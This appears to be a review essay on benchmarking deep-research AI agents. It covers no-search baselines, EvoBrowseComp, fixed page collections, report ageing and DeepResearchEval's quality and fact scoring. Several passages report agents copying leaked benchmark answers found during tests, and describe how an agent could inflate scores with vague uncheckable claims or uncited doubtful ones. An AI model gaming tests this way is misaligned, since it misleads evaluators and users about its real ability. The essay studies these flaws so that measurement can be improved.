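To check whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers had a separate group of people attempt both sets, with at least two hours per question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for someone who starts with no idea of the answer. The agents finished many BrowseComp questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they were checking a hunch, but rarely did so on the new set.

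The new benchmark also separates the two models with similar totals. MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 60.4% and 61.4% per try on BrowseComp with tools, but scored 28.0% and 38.3% on the recent questions. DeepSeek's larger search gain predicted this gap, which the BrowseComp scores did not. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that search gain is informative even though it is hard to measure cleanly.

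BrowseComp rankings still partly predict performance on the recent questions, so the claim that they no longer do goes too far. The rank correlation between the two was 0.74, which is fairly high (1 would be an identical order). The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese version was 0.87, but with eleven models the difference between the two correlations could be chance. The four commercial models took the top four places on the recent questions and four of the top five on BrowseComp. Most of the changes in rank were further down, where DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the recent questions.

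### Renewing the questions automatically

A benchmark of recent facts goes out of date quickly. The scores below 2% are for models from the first half of 2026, and models released since may know some of the answers. Replacing the questions would require paying annotators and verifiers again, and LiveBrowseComp acknowledges that this makes the benchmark hard to scale.

A team at Tencent has automated the work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, present 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that three agents built together, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2:

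- One agent searches the live web for facts from 2026 or later and combines them with older ones into a question. The final answer must depend on a new fact.
- Another checks the new facts against further sources and discards older facts that are too well known.
- The last one turns the question into a graph, looks for clues that do no work and for shortcuts to the answer, and tells the searching agent what to fix.

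The agents go through at least five rounds for each question. Six models then each try to answer it three times. The researchers discard the question if all six models succeed, or if more than 80% of the attempts agree on the same wrong answer. Such agreement suggests that the question has a second valid answer.

People checked 400 of the questions, and 87.8% had correct evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence. That is good for an automatic process, but about one question in eight has a fault. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with tools, at 46.2% in English and 38.3% in Chinese. Without them it scored 9.0% and 14.0%, so search added 37.2 points in English and 24.3 in Chinese. Most other models scored under 5% in English without tools.

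DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-highest no-search score in both languages, 6.3% and 10.3%, ahead of much newer models. It also wrote the questions, so it may be good at guessing answers to questions that follow its own patterns, but the scores are so low that this is only a suspicion.

EvoBrowseComp plans to renew its question set once a year by running the best models of the day without tools, removing the questions that most of them answer correctly, and generating new ones from later facts. Repeating the filter in this way is a sensible use of the baseline. But generating the first set, though automatic, took about 40,000 GPU hours, and according to the paper, the computing required and the scarcity of new facts both rule out more frequent updates. A model released ten months after an update could therefore know a good part of the set. The majority rule also leaves in questions that only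 the best-informed model can answer from memory, which gives that model an advantage.

Search gains from different benchmarks should be compared with caution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points on BrowseComp in the earlier study but only 15.7 on EvoBrowseComp in English. The questions differ, but so do the limits, which were 250 steps in the earlier study and 40 tool calls on EvoBrowseComp. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash model exceeded the 40 calls on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at the next setting down. Search gain therefore depends on the software around the model and its settings as well as on the model.

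### Search gain for reports

No-search baselines for long reports are much rarer, and they give a different picture. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, had experts turn 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, into report tasks. They then compared models that reason without search with the same models using web search. Scores are out of 10, and these are the search gains:

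| Dimension | Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fulfilling the request | −0.81 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Soundness of analysis | −0.88 | −0.56 | −0.16 |
| Structure | −0.89 | −0.74 | −0.07 |
| Format and style | −1.27 | −0.74 | −0.08 |
| Ethics | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Integrity of information | +3.96 | +4.65 | +3.46 |
| Sufficiency of information | +1.55 | +3.40 | +2.01 |
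| Average of all seven | +0.18 | +0.74 | +0.73 |

Search lowered every score except the two for evidence, some slightly and others clearly. Han, Kim and colleagues suggest that a large amount of outside material can make the question and the argument less clear. Another explanation is that the tasks start from academic questions that models can partly answer from memory. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests on the original Humanity's Last Exam questions, models scored up to 50.2% without search, and search added less than 10 points for several models.

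The gains in evidence are large partly because of how evidence is scored. The checker tests whether the pages cited in a report support its claims, and a model without search can only cite pages it remembers. The gains still matter because a reader who wants to check a claim needs a working source. They would be missed by anyone who looked only at the average scores, which barely change with search, or only at the writing scores, which fall.

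The tasks that Wang, Chen and colleagues developed from simple questions have checkpoints for facts and conclusions, so they should depend more on search. Removing the tools from ten models lowered their scores by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the loss split evenly between evidence and analysis. Wang, Chen and colleagues call these drops large and say that the tasks contain obscure information that models rarely store. But a loss of 0.14 seems modest for tasks that took hundreds of tool calls to build. If the leading model lost that much on the full question, its score would fall from 0.86 to about 0.72 without tools. The hints in the full question may help a model that can't search, but a task doesn't necessarily need much searching to answer just because it took a lot to write.

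Search can also raise scores by letting an agent find published answers. *PACE* (2026) describes an agent that researches and proves mathematical statements. It produced complete proofs for 35% of the problems without the web, 39% with a frozen collection of abstracts from earlier papers, and 57% with the live web. *PACE* notes that the live web can contain the published solutions, so some of the 22-point gain may come from copying rather than skilled use of the literature.

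### Whether knowledge should count against an agent

Users usually have no reason to mind when an agent relies on memory, although the discussion so far has treated memory as a contaminant. The commuter doesn't care whether an agent already knew which bikes are light, as long as the advice is right and the price is current. Human experts also rely on memory, as when a bicycle mechanic starts with three likely models and then checks them.

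*AgentIR* (2026) makes good use of the same habit. It passes the agent's reasoning to the search engine along with the query, because that reasoning contains guesses about the answer. In the paper's example, an agent has worked out that a certain award is a Grammy, which greatly narrows the search for the artist. The paper argues that such guesses are better than ones from memory alone, because the agent makes them in light of what it has already found. On this view, a query that starts from the model's own hypothesis is often a good one.

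Both views can be right, because a guess helps only if the agent drops it when the evidence contradicts it. The troubling result in *LiveBrowseComp* is that agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, not that they began with hypotheses. An agent that guesses well but ignores evidence will do fine on familiar subjects and badly on new ones, such as a bike recall from last month.

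The score with search is therefore the better guide for someone whose questions resemble the benchmark's. Search gain is more useful for predicting how an agent will do on events after its training or on a company's private files. Publishing both takes little work compared with building a benchmark. DeepResearchEval would need 100 more reports for each underlying model, written without tools and graded by the same judge and fact-checker. If those reports scored nearly as high on quality as the agents' reports, the quality ranking would mostly reflect how well the models write and what they already know.

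## Live web or a fixed set of pages: leaked answers and ageing tasks

A no-search baseline measures what a model knows before it searches, but not what the agent finds once it does. On the live web, an agent may find up-to-date facts, such as the sodium content on a veggie burger's current label, but it may also find the benchmark question itself, published with its answer.

The main argument for testing on the live web is that users have to deal with it. The commuter needs this week's price, and an agent that can't cope with blocked pages, stale reviews and advertising will give poor advice however well it does on a fixed collection. A fixed collection, though, gives every agent the same pages. If two agents attempt a task on the live web three months apart, the evidence may have changed, and nobody can repeat either run exactly. The makers of a fixed collection can also keep the answers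 out of it, or at least know which pages contain them.

### Three kinds of leak

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent comes across benchmark questions or answers on the web during a test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured it on 6,803 medical questions from six sets. Copies of such questions are common on revision sites, flashcard collections and forums. Most runs used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, because it shows every query it makes and every page it opens. It comes from Alibaba, where some of the researchers work.

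They distinguish three kinds of leak and detect each in a different way:

- Benchmark metadata leakage means that the search results include a web address connected with the benchmark or with exam questions, such as a dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. A program compares each address with a list of telltale words.
- Question-context leakage means that a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
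- Explicit answer leakage means that a page has both the question and the correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and reports a leak only if the question appears word for word with the right answer attached.

The metadata count is the least reliable. The list of telltale words includes "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could match, while an exam site that isn't on the list would go unnoticed. The answer detector is much more reliable. On a human-labelled sample, every leak it reported was real, and it found 83% of the leaks in the sample, so its counts are probably a little low.

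### What the leaks add to a score

| Question set | Questions | Share with a leaked answer | Score without search | Score with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
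| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Once the agent had seen an answer, it usually gave that answer. On questions where it found the answer but no separate page with only the question, it was right more than 95% of the time on four of the six sets, though one of those four, Humanity's Last Exam, had only one such question. On MedXpertQA it was right 73% of the time, so the researchers' claim that accuracy passes 95% regardless of difficulty is overstated. Seeing only the wording of a question didn't reliably help, and on MedMCQA the agent got 62% of those questions right, well below its average.

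Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The figure seems to come from comparing the agent's 24.8% on the whole set with its 20.8% on the questions that triggered no leak of any kind. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so copied answers can account for at most two of those four points. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, and they may not be. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with a metadata leak, perhaps because hard questions lead to longer searches, which have more chances to turn up a suspicious address.

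Counting only leaked answers gives a firmer estimate. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the rest. If the leaked questions were otherwise typical, the leaks added roughly two and a half points to its score. The same calculation for MedQA gives 0.2 points. Leaks therefore matter most for an old, widely copied exam. They can also occur on BrowseComp. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a few runs used leaked benchmark material and corrects the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

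### Why a no-search baseline misses them

Tongyi DeepResearch scored 89.00% on MedQA without search and 91.28% with it. The no-search score shows that the model already knew enough medicine, or had seen enough of the questions in training, to answer most of them correctly. It does not reveal that, with search, the agent opened pages containing the answers to 34 of the questions.

MedMCQA is more worrying because its no-search baseline shows no obvious problem. Search added 15 points, but the agent had come across the answer key for a quarter of the questions. Search gain doesn't distinguish between copied answers and ones the agent worked out from a medical textbook, so the 15 points may overstate how much the questions need retrieval and how good the agent is at it.

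Leaks can also be common but barely affect the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research. For 60 of them, it visited a page that held both the question and its answer. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaked answers had little room to raise its score. Google doesn't show the agent's full search record, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the answers. On a benchmark where it scored 40% without search, the same leakage rate could invalidate the result.

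Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent it from finding leaked answers. Valyu's agent draws on curated collections such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. It met no leaked answers on MedQA, but on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, the leakage rate was 78% according to the main text, or 65 questions in 100 according to the appendix. Leakage depends on whether the agent can search the material used to write the questions.

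### A fixed collection for BrowseComp

The most direct remedy is to have the agent search a fixed set of pages instead of the live web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built the fixed collection that the LiveBrowseComp experiments later used. BrowseComp supplies answers without sources, so they gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 returned nothing usable, and another 137 because at least one page wouldn't download. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue. The final set keeps 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

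The collection also needed pages that could mislead an agent, so the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler searches and saved the pages that Google returned. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of six supporting documents and 76 distracting ones per question.

Because the pages stay the same, a researcher can change the search tool and leave everything else alone. Chen, Ma and colleagues compared BM25, a long-established method that matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. These are some of their results for models from 2025:

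| Model | Correct with keyword search | Correct with search by meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points from a better search tool and made slightly fewer searches. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents at once, it answered 93.5% of the questions, so most of its failures came from not finding the right documents. The search tool also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second of these five with keyword search and last with search by meaning. On the live web, each company uses its own search engine, so readers can't tell from a leaderboard how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the search engine.

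This is an argument for fixed collections, but it also limits what they can show, because the ranking they produce is specific to one search tool. Scores also depend on the collection's size. The researchers added pages from a general web collection to reach 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times as many as before (they write "roughly 10 times"). With search by meaning, the score of Qwen3-32B, a small open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. The two search tools still ranked in the same order, which supports the researchers' view that the small collection is adequate for comparisons. However, they retested only weak models, and a strong agent that makes twenty searches per question might be affected differently.

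### Stored pages behind a live search engine

FutureSearch, a company that does research for clients, combines live search with stored pages. Its benchmark, *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), has 89 tasks, such as finding the original source of a claim or listing satellites that were hit by debris. (It is different from Du and colleagues' similarly named DeepResearch Bench.) When an agent searches, the software sends its query to Google, then removes every result it has no stored copy of. A model writes new previews from the stored pages, and the agent sees what looks like an ordinary list of results.

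For each task, a program had already run a broad set of searches and saved the pages it found. It saved a median of about 15,000 pages for tasks that require one number and 111,000 for tasks that require evidence on a question. Today's Google still determines the order of the results, so present-day information slightly affects searches of the past web. Bosse and colleagues assume this effect is minimal but haven't tested it.

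Eleven models were tested on both the live web and the stored pages within two months. Nine scored lower on the stored pages, and the average drop was about three points out of 100. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51 to 46, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 45 to 46, tying with o3. The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.92, but the order of the top four differs, which matters to someone choosing between them.

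Pages missing from a snapshot can lower or raise scores. If the crawl missed the page with the answer, every agent fails. If it missed the misleading pages, the task becomes too easy. Bosse and colleagues consider this the harder problem, because one can predict the path to the right answer but not all the paths to wrong ones. A snapshot, like a no-search filter, also becomes less useful as newer models appear, so it needs replacing from time to time.

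A more basic limitation is that FutureSearch couldn't connect commercial products to its stored pages. It had to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the others on the live web, and leave out the quarter of its tasks that require blocking a page with the worked-out answer. Outside researchers can connect an open model to any search tool, but they can't replace the search built into a finished product, which is a good reason for product tests such as DeepResearchEval to use the live web.

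### Training in simulation

Fixed collections are also used to train agents, and the evidence for them is stronger there. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) is a free sandbox that lets researchers work without relying on commercial search services. In December 2026, the Allen Institute for AI went further with a small open agent trained entirely on simulated search, which it presented in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. To build the simulation, Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, had an agent explore a set of documents and write questions about them. They then predicted what another agent would search for and downloaded the pages for those searches once.

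The researchers compared two versions of the agent on the live web. The one trained in simulation answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, the one trained with live search 35.4%, and the untrained model 27.5%. Search fees were $17.52 for the simulated training and $4,548 for the live training. The researchers conclude that there is no gap between simulated and live search, although they note that earlier work found one.

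Both versions took their final test on the live web, so that result shows that skills learned in simulation carry over. It doesn't support testing on fixed pages, because it doesn't show that an agent would get the same score in both places, and FutureSearch's comparison suggests that it often wouldn't. Another finding seems to complicate the relation further, since training with a weaker search tool produced agents that searched more persistently and did better on the live web.

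### How quickly a good report goes out of date

Leaked answers are a problem mainly for tasks with one right answer. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that tasks without one still age. Its 77 tasks, all written by people, ask for things like a bag under $75 for a full day's hiking, and any bag that meets the conditions is acceptable. The researchers fix the conditions in advance. At grading time, the software opens the pages the agent cited to check whether they still support what it wrote.

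To measure ageing, they graded one set of outputs for all 77 tasks three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Random variation in the judge is too small to explain this drop of seven and a half points, since five gradings of another set of outputs against unchanged evidence differed by less than one point. The drop therefore came from changes in the web. If the commuter's agent recommends a bike at €1,450 and the shop then raises the price to €1,550, the bike is over budget and the cited page contradicts the report. Some pages may also have become unreachable, which makes a claim uncheckable rather than wrong.

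The tasks held up much better. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly. Scores did not decline systematically and the agents ranked in the same order, although about one in eight comparisons on single tasks came out differently. So an open task can stay usable for at least a month while a report written for it decays. A tester who grades one agent's reports today and another's next month would penalise the second agent for the delay.

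### How far persona tasks escape

DeepResearchEval's tasks have no answer key for an agent to find. They also aren't drawn from a particular web page, which avoids the overlap that affected Valyu's agent on PubMedQA. In these respects they are less exposed to leaked answers than exam questions or BrowseComp.

Report tasks are less safe from other kinds of leak. The tasks are public, so an agent working on the plant-based meat request could find a report that another agent wrote for it and copy its structure, sources and figures. Published grading criteria would help an agent even more. The criteria for one of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, for example, would show it what to include and which mistakes lose points. No study covered here has measured how often this happens with report tasks. Testers could check easily by searching every page an agent opens for the wording of the task, since a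 distinctive 28-word request is unlikely to appear on an unrelated page.

A task dated "as of 15 August 2025" has a fixed correct answer, but live web pages keep changing. By late 2026, a manufacturer's site would show the current recipe, so an agent would need an archived label to report the old sodium content. Even if it found one, a fact-checker reading the current label might mark the correct figure wrong. The task can also become easier, because someone may since have published a review of the 2025 market, and one search could then find what once took twenty. An undated request avoids the problem of old labels, but every agent then has to be tested at about the same time.

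Generating new tasks solves most of these problems, and both *DeepResearchEval* and *MiroEval* allow for it, but scores from different rounds then no longer measure the same thing. Suppose one agent scores 78 on January's tasks and a newer one scores 82 on July's. If the older agent scores 81 on July's tasks, three of the four points came from the change of tasks. Rerunning the older agent is easy if its model is open, because anyone can download and keep it. The January version of a commercial product may no longer be available in July.

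## What the report scores measure, and how systems have scored

Even when two agents attempt the same tasks in the same week, their scores depend on what the graders reward. DeepResearchEval gives each report a quality score and a factual ratio, which is the share of checked statements that its fact-checking agent labels Right. Wang and colleagues keep the two separate because checking facts requires web searches, while a judge can assess quality just by reading the report. In their tests, the agent with the highest factual ratio ranked eighth out of nine for quality.

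### From criteria to a quality score

Four dimensions of quality apply to every task. Coverage is the breadth, depth and relevance of the material, and insight is the depth, originality and logic of the analysis. Instruction-following is how accurately the report meets the request's requirements. Clarity is how easy the report is to read and understand.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM judge, then invents one to three more dimensions for each task. It came up with three for the plant-based meat request:

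- Classification rigor: whether the report applies a framework such as NOVA clearly, consistently and with scientific validity.
- Cross-regional synthesis: whether it explains the differences between the US and EU markets or just lists them.
- Recommendation actionability: whether the public-health advice is specific and follows from the findings.

Gemini gives every dimension a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It also writes one to ten criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1 within the dimension. Finally, it reads the report and scores each criterion from 0 to 10, with a short justification. The quality score has the same form as PDR-Bench's personalisation score:

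S = Σ W_d × (Σ w_dc × s_dc)

Here W_d and w_dc are the weights of the dimensions and criteria, and s_dc is the score on a criterion.

This example uses made-up numbers to show how a report on plant-based meat might score on classification rigor, a dimension with two criteria. The report scores 8 for explaining what counts as ultra-processed (weight 0.6) and 5 for applying the same rule to every product (weight 0.4), so its score for the dimension is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8.

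| Dimension | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 0.20 | 8.0 | 1.60 |
| Insight | 0.15 | 7.0 | 1.05 |
| Instruction-following | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| Clarity | 0.05 | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| Classification rigor | 0.20 | 6.8 | 1.36 |
| Cross-regional synthesis | 0.15 | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| Recommendation actionability | 0.15 | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 6.96 |

If a misplaced decimal point made every sodium figure in the report ten times too low, its score should still be 6.96, because the report would still cover sodium, compare the two markets and base its advice on its own findings. Wang and colleagues tell Gemini to ignore factual accuracy when it invents the dimensions, weights them and scores the report.

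This avoids penalising the same error twice, but some of the dimensions are hard to separate from the facts. For example, a judge can't really assess the scientific validity of a classification without considering whether it is correct. A confident misclassification can score as well as a correct one if Gemini follows its instructions, and if it doesn't, its own memory of nutrition science affects the score. Either way, a high quality score is weak evidence that the report is right.

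### How the fact-checker labels a statement

The factual ratio comes from a different model, GPT-5-mini. It first splits the report into parts, keeping each heading with the text below it. A fact-checking agent built on the same model then takes each part, along with the original request, and picks out statements about things like numbers, dates, events, places and people. It can search Google, open web pages and read Wikipedia, for up to 30 turns. Each statement gets one of three labels:

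- Right means that the statement matches reliable public information.
- Wrong means that reliable sources contradict the statement, or that it mixes accurate and inaccurate content.
- Unknown means that there isn't enough information, or that part of the statement is correct and the agent can't verify the rest.

If the agent checks 50 statements and labels 38 Right, 4 Wrong and 8 Unknown, the factual ratio is 38/50, or 76%.

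Wang and colleagues tell the agent to concentrate on core claims that it can verify publicly, so the ratio depends partly on which statements it checks. It checked about one statement per 220 characters in DeepSeek's reports and one per 900 characters in OpenAI's, which were more than seven times as long. OpenAI's reports may contain more discussion and fewer facts. But the agent may also skip more claims when a report is long, in which case the ratio for a long report is based on a smaller share of its claims.

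The score also depends on how an agent divides facts between sentences. Suppose a report gives the sodium content of two burgers and gets one of them wrong. If both figures are in one statement, the whole statement is Wrong, and the report scores 0 out of 1. If each burger has its own sentence, it scores 1 out of 2. An agent that puts several facts in each sentence could therefore get a lower ratio than one that makes the same mistakes but states each fact separately.

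The line between Wrong and Unknown is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In one published example, a report stated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines and had begun mass production at 5 nanometres. The checker found support for the first claim but no reliable confirmation of the second, and labelled the statement Wrong. Unknown seems to fit better, since the evidence didn't contradict the second claim. The choice doesn't affect the factual ratio, which treats both labels as failures, but it matters for measuring how often an agent makes false statements.

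### Comparing a report with another report

DeepResearch Bench also has four general dimensions, much like those in DeepResearchEval, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again chooses the weights and criteria for each task. The main difference is that the judge reads two reports at once. Du and colleagues found in early experiments that a judge reading reports one at a time gave nearly all of them high scores, which hid real differences. So they gave it a reference report to score on the same criteria. The final score is

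S_final = S_report / (S_report + S_reference)

multiplied by 100. A report as good as the reference scores 50. If the judge gives the report 6 and the reference 8, the final score is 6/14, or about 43.

The April 2025 version of Google's deep research agent wrote the reference reports. A later report from the same agent should therefore score close to 50 almost by design, and Gemini's agent got 48.9. For other systems, the score measures how close their reports came to Gemini's. Working backwards through the formula gives only a rough estimate of these gaps, because each published score is an average over 100 tasks.

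| Agent | Overall score | Approximate share of the reference's score | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 48.9 | 96% | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI | 47.0 | 89% | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity | 42.3 | 73% | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok | 40.2 | 67% | 83.6% | 8.2 |

Grok's reports earned only about two-thirds as many points as the references, even though Grok scored less than nine points below Gemini. Du and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the rankings and proportional differences rather than the scores themselves.

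The last two columns come from a separate citation check. A model pairs each cited statement with the web address given for it and merges duplicates. After the page is downloaded, the model checks whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement, and the final column is the number of those pairs.

This check skips every claim without a citation, so a report with ten well-sourced sentences and a hundred unsourced ones could score 100%. It also doesn't test whether a source is right. If a blog gives an old sodium figure and the report copies it faithfully, the citation passes. DeepResearchEval's fact-checker would probably catch that error, because it looks for its own evidence. But it will accept a true statement with a dead or irrelevant link, which doesn't help a reader who wants to check the source.

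Perplexity had the best citation accuracy of the four agents in DeepResearch Bench but the lowest factual ratio of the nine in DeepResearchEval. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and the product may have changed in between. Still, an agent could easily score high on citation accuracy and low on factual ratio by quoting weak sources faithfully, or by leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

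### Nine agents in 2025

Wang and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial agents. They gathered most of them between 19 August and 8 September 2025 and DeepSeek's on 10 November, so the results are now history. These are the quality scores, out of 10:

| Agent | Quality | Task-specific | Insight | Coverage | Clarity | Instruction-following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
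| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 | 7.17 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Doubao | 7.06 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Manus | 5.95 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
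| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Gemini's agent led on every dimension and finished almost a point ahead of Claude. A Google model scored the reports, but Gemini also came first when GPT-5 was the judge. The Claude row is labelled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September, but Wang and colleagues date its reports to August. Either the dates or the model name must be wrong.

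Instruction-following scores are so high that they hardly separate the better agents. Wang and colleagues told the judge that most reports should score between 4 and 8 and that scores above 9 should be rare, yet five of the nine agents averaged more than 9 on this dimension. Scores for insight and the task-specific dimensions vary much more between agents.

Every agent scored lower on the task-specific dimensions than on any of the general ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are good at general synthesis but often fail to meet the particular demands of a task. That may be true, but the scores also depend on how demanding Gemini made the task-specific dimensions, which the agents never saw. In the plant-based meat task, for instance, the dimension for cross-regional synthesis includes explaining the data through differences in regulation and nutritional standards, which the request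 didn't mention. A report could do everything the user asked and still lose points for omitting this. That would help explain why Grok averaged 9.6 for following instructions but 6.0 on the task-specific dimensions.

More than half of the quality score seems to rest on the task-specific dimensions, which a language model generates for each task. OpenAI's four general scores average 8.1, its task-specific score is 6.7, and its overall score is 7.28, which is about 59% of the way from 8.1 to 6.7. If the general dimensions have equal weights, the task-specific ones therefore carry about 59% of the total weight. The same calculation gives between 56% and 65% for all nine agents. This is only a rough estimate, because the weights differ from task to task.

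Longer reports also tended to score better. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between length and quality was about 0.62, with average lengths ranging from DeepSeek's 5,500 characters to Gemini's 52,000 or so. This is partly fair, since a report needs space to cover a subject, though a busy reader might still prefer a shorter one. Length didn't guarantee a good score. Manus wrote the fourth-longest reports but came eighth, while Claude came second with slightly shorter ones.

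### The same agents ranked on facts

The systems rank very differently when scored on factual accuracy. The last column shows Right statements as a share of Right and Wrong statements combined, excluding Unknown ones.

| Agent | Statements checked per report | Right (factual ratio) | Wrong | Unknown | Right, leaving out Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 57.9 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 95.5% |
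| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 | 37.5 | 72.4% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 89.0% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 69.5% | 9.2% | 21.3% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 61.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% | 79.9% |

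(Qwen's three labels add up to only 98% of its statements in the published results, so its figures may be slightly off.)

The quality and fact rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.08. Manus ranked eighth on quality and first on facts, DeepSeek last and third, and Claude second and eighth. Someone who chose an agent from the quality table alone might pick Claude over OpenAI's agent for its slightly better reports, but the checker could confirm only 61% of Claude's statements, compared with 76% of those from OpenAI's agent.

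One possible explanation is that Manus mostly reported well-documented facts with little analysis, which would fit its low score for insight. Claude may have made more claims that went beyond its sources. However, Gemini scored highest for insight and second highest for facts, so good analysis doesn't have to come with more doubtful facts.

Wang and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that there may be a trade-off between factual accuracy and the number of statements, with DeepSeek avoiding errors by making few. Gemini's reports had the most checked statements and the second-highest ratio, while Qwen's had fewer than half as many and a lower ratio. The correlation between the number of statements and the ratio is only about −0.07, although nine agents are too few to rule out a modest trade-off.

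### Whether an unverifiable claim is a failure

Every agent had roughly two to four times as many Unknown statements as Wrong ones, so statements the checker couldn't confirm lower the factual ratio more than those it found to be false. Perplexity's factual ratio was 58.9%; the checker found evidence against about 15% of its statements and couldn't settle the other 26%.

The scores count Unknown statements as failures. Leaving those statements out raises every score, with Perplexity going from 58.9% to about 80% and Manus from 82.3% to about 95.5%. The ranking barely changes, although OpenAI passes DeepSeek and Claude passes Grok.

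Leaving out the Unknown statements also changes how big the differences look. The gap between the scores for Manus and Perplexity shrinks from 23 points to 16, but the ratio between their failure rates grows. By the original measure, Perplexity's failure rate is 41%, a little over twice the 18% for Manus. Among the statements that the checker could settle, Perplexity was wrong in 20%, more than four times the 4.5% for Manus.

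Counting Unknown as a failure makes sense from the user's point of view. If an agent with a search engine and 30 turns can't confirm a figure, Elena, the invented dietitian, probably can't confirm it quickly either, and she shouldn't print it in her magazine. The strict ratio also removes an easy way to cheat. Suppose an agent makes 100 statements, of which 60 are Right, 20 Wrong and 20 Unknown. If it replaces the 20 wrong statements with vague ones that nobody can check, its readers are no better informed, and its factual ratio stays at 60%. If the ratio excluded Unknown statements, the same change would raise it from 75% to 100%.

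But a statement can be Unknown because of the checker's limits. The sodium figure might be on a label that exists online only as a photograph, or in a report behind a paywall. An agent that finds obscure but accurate sources could get a lower ratio than one that repeats Wikipedia. A false sodium figure also lowers the strict ratio no more than an unconfirmed one, although the false one can do more harm.

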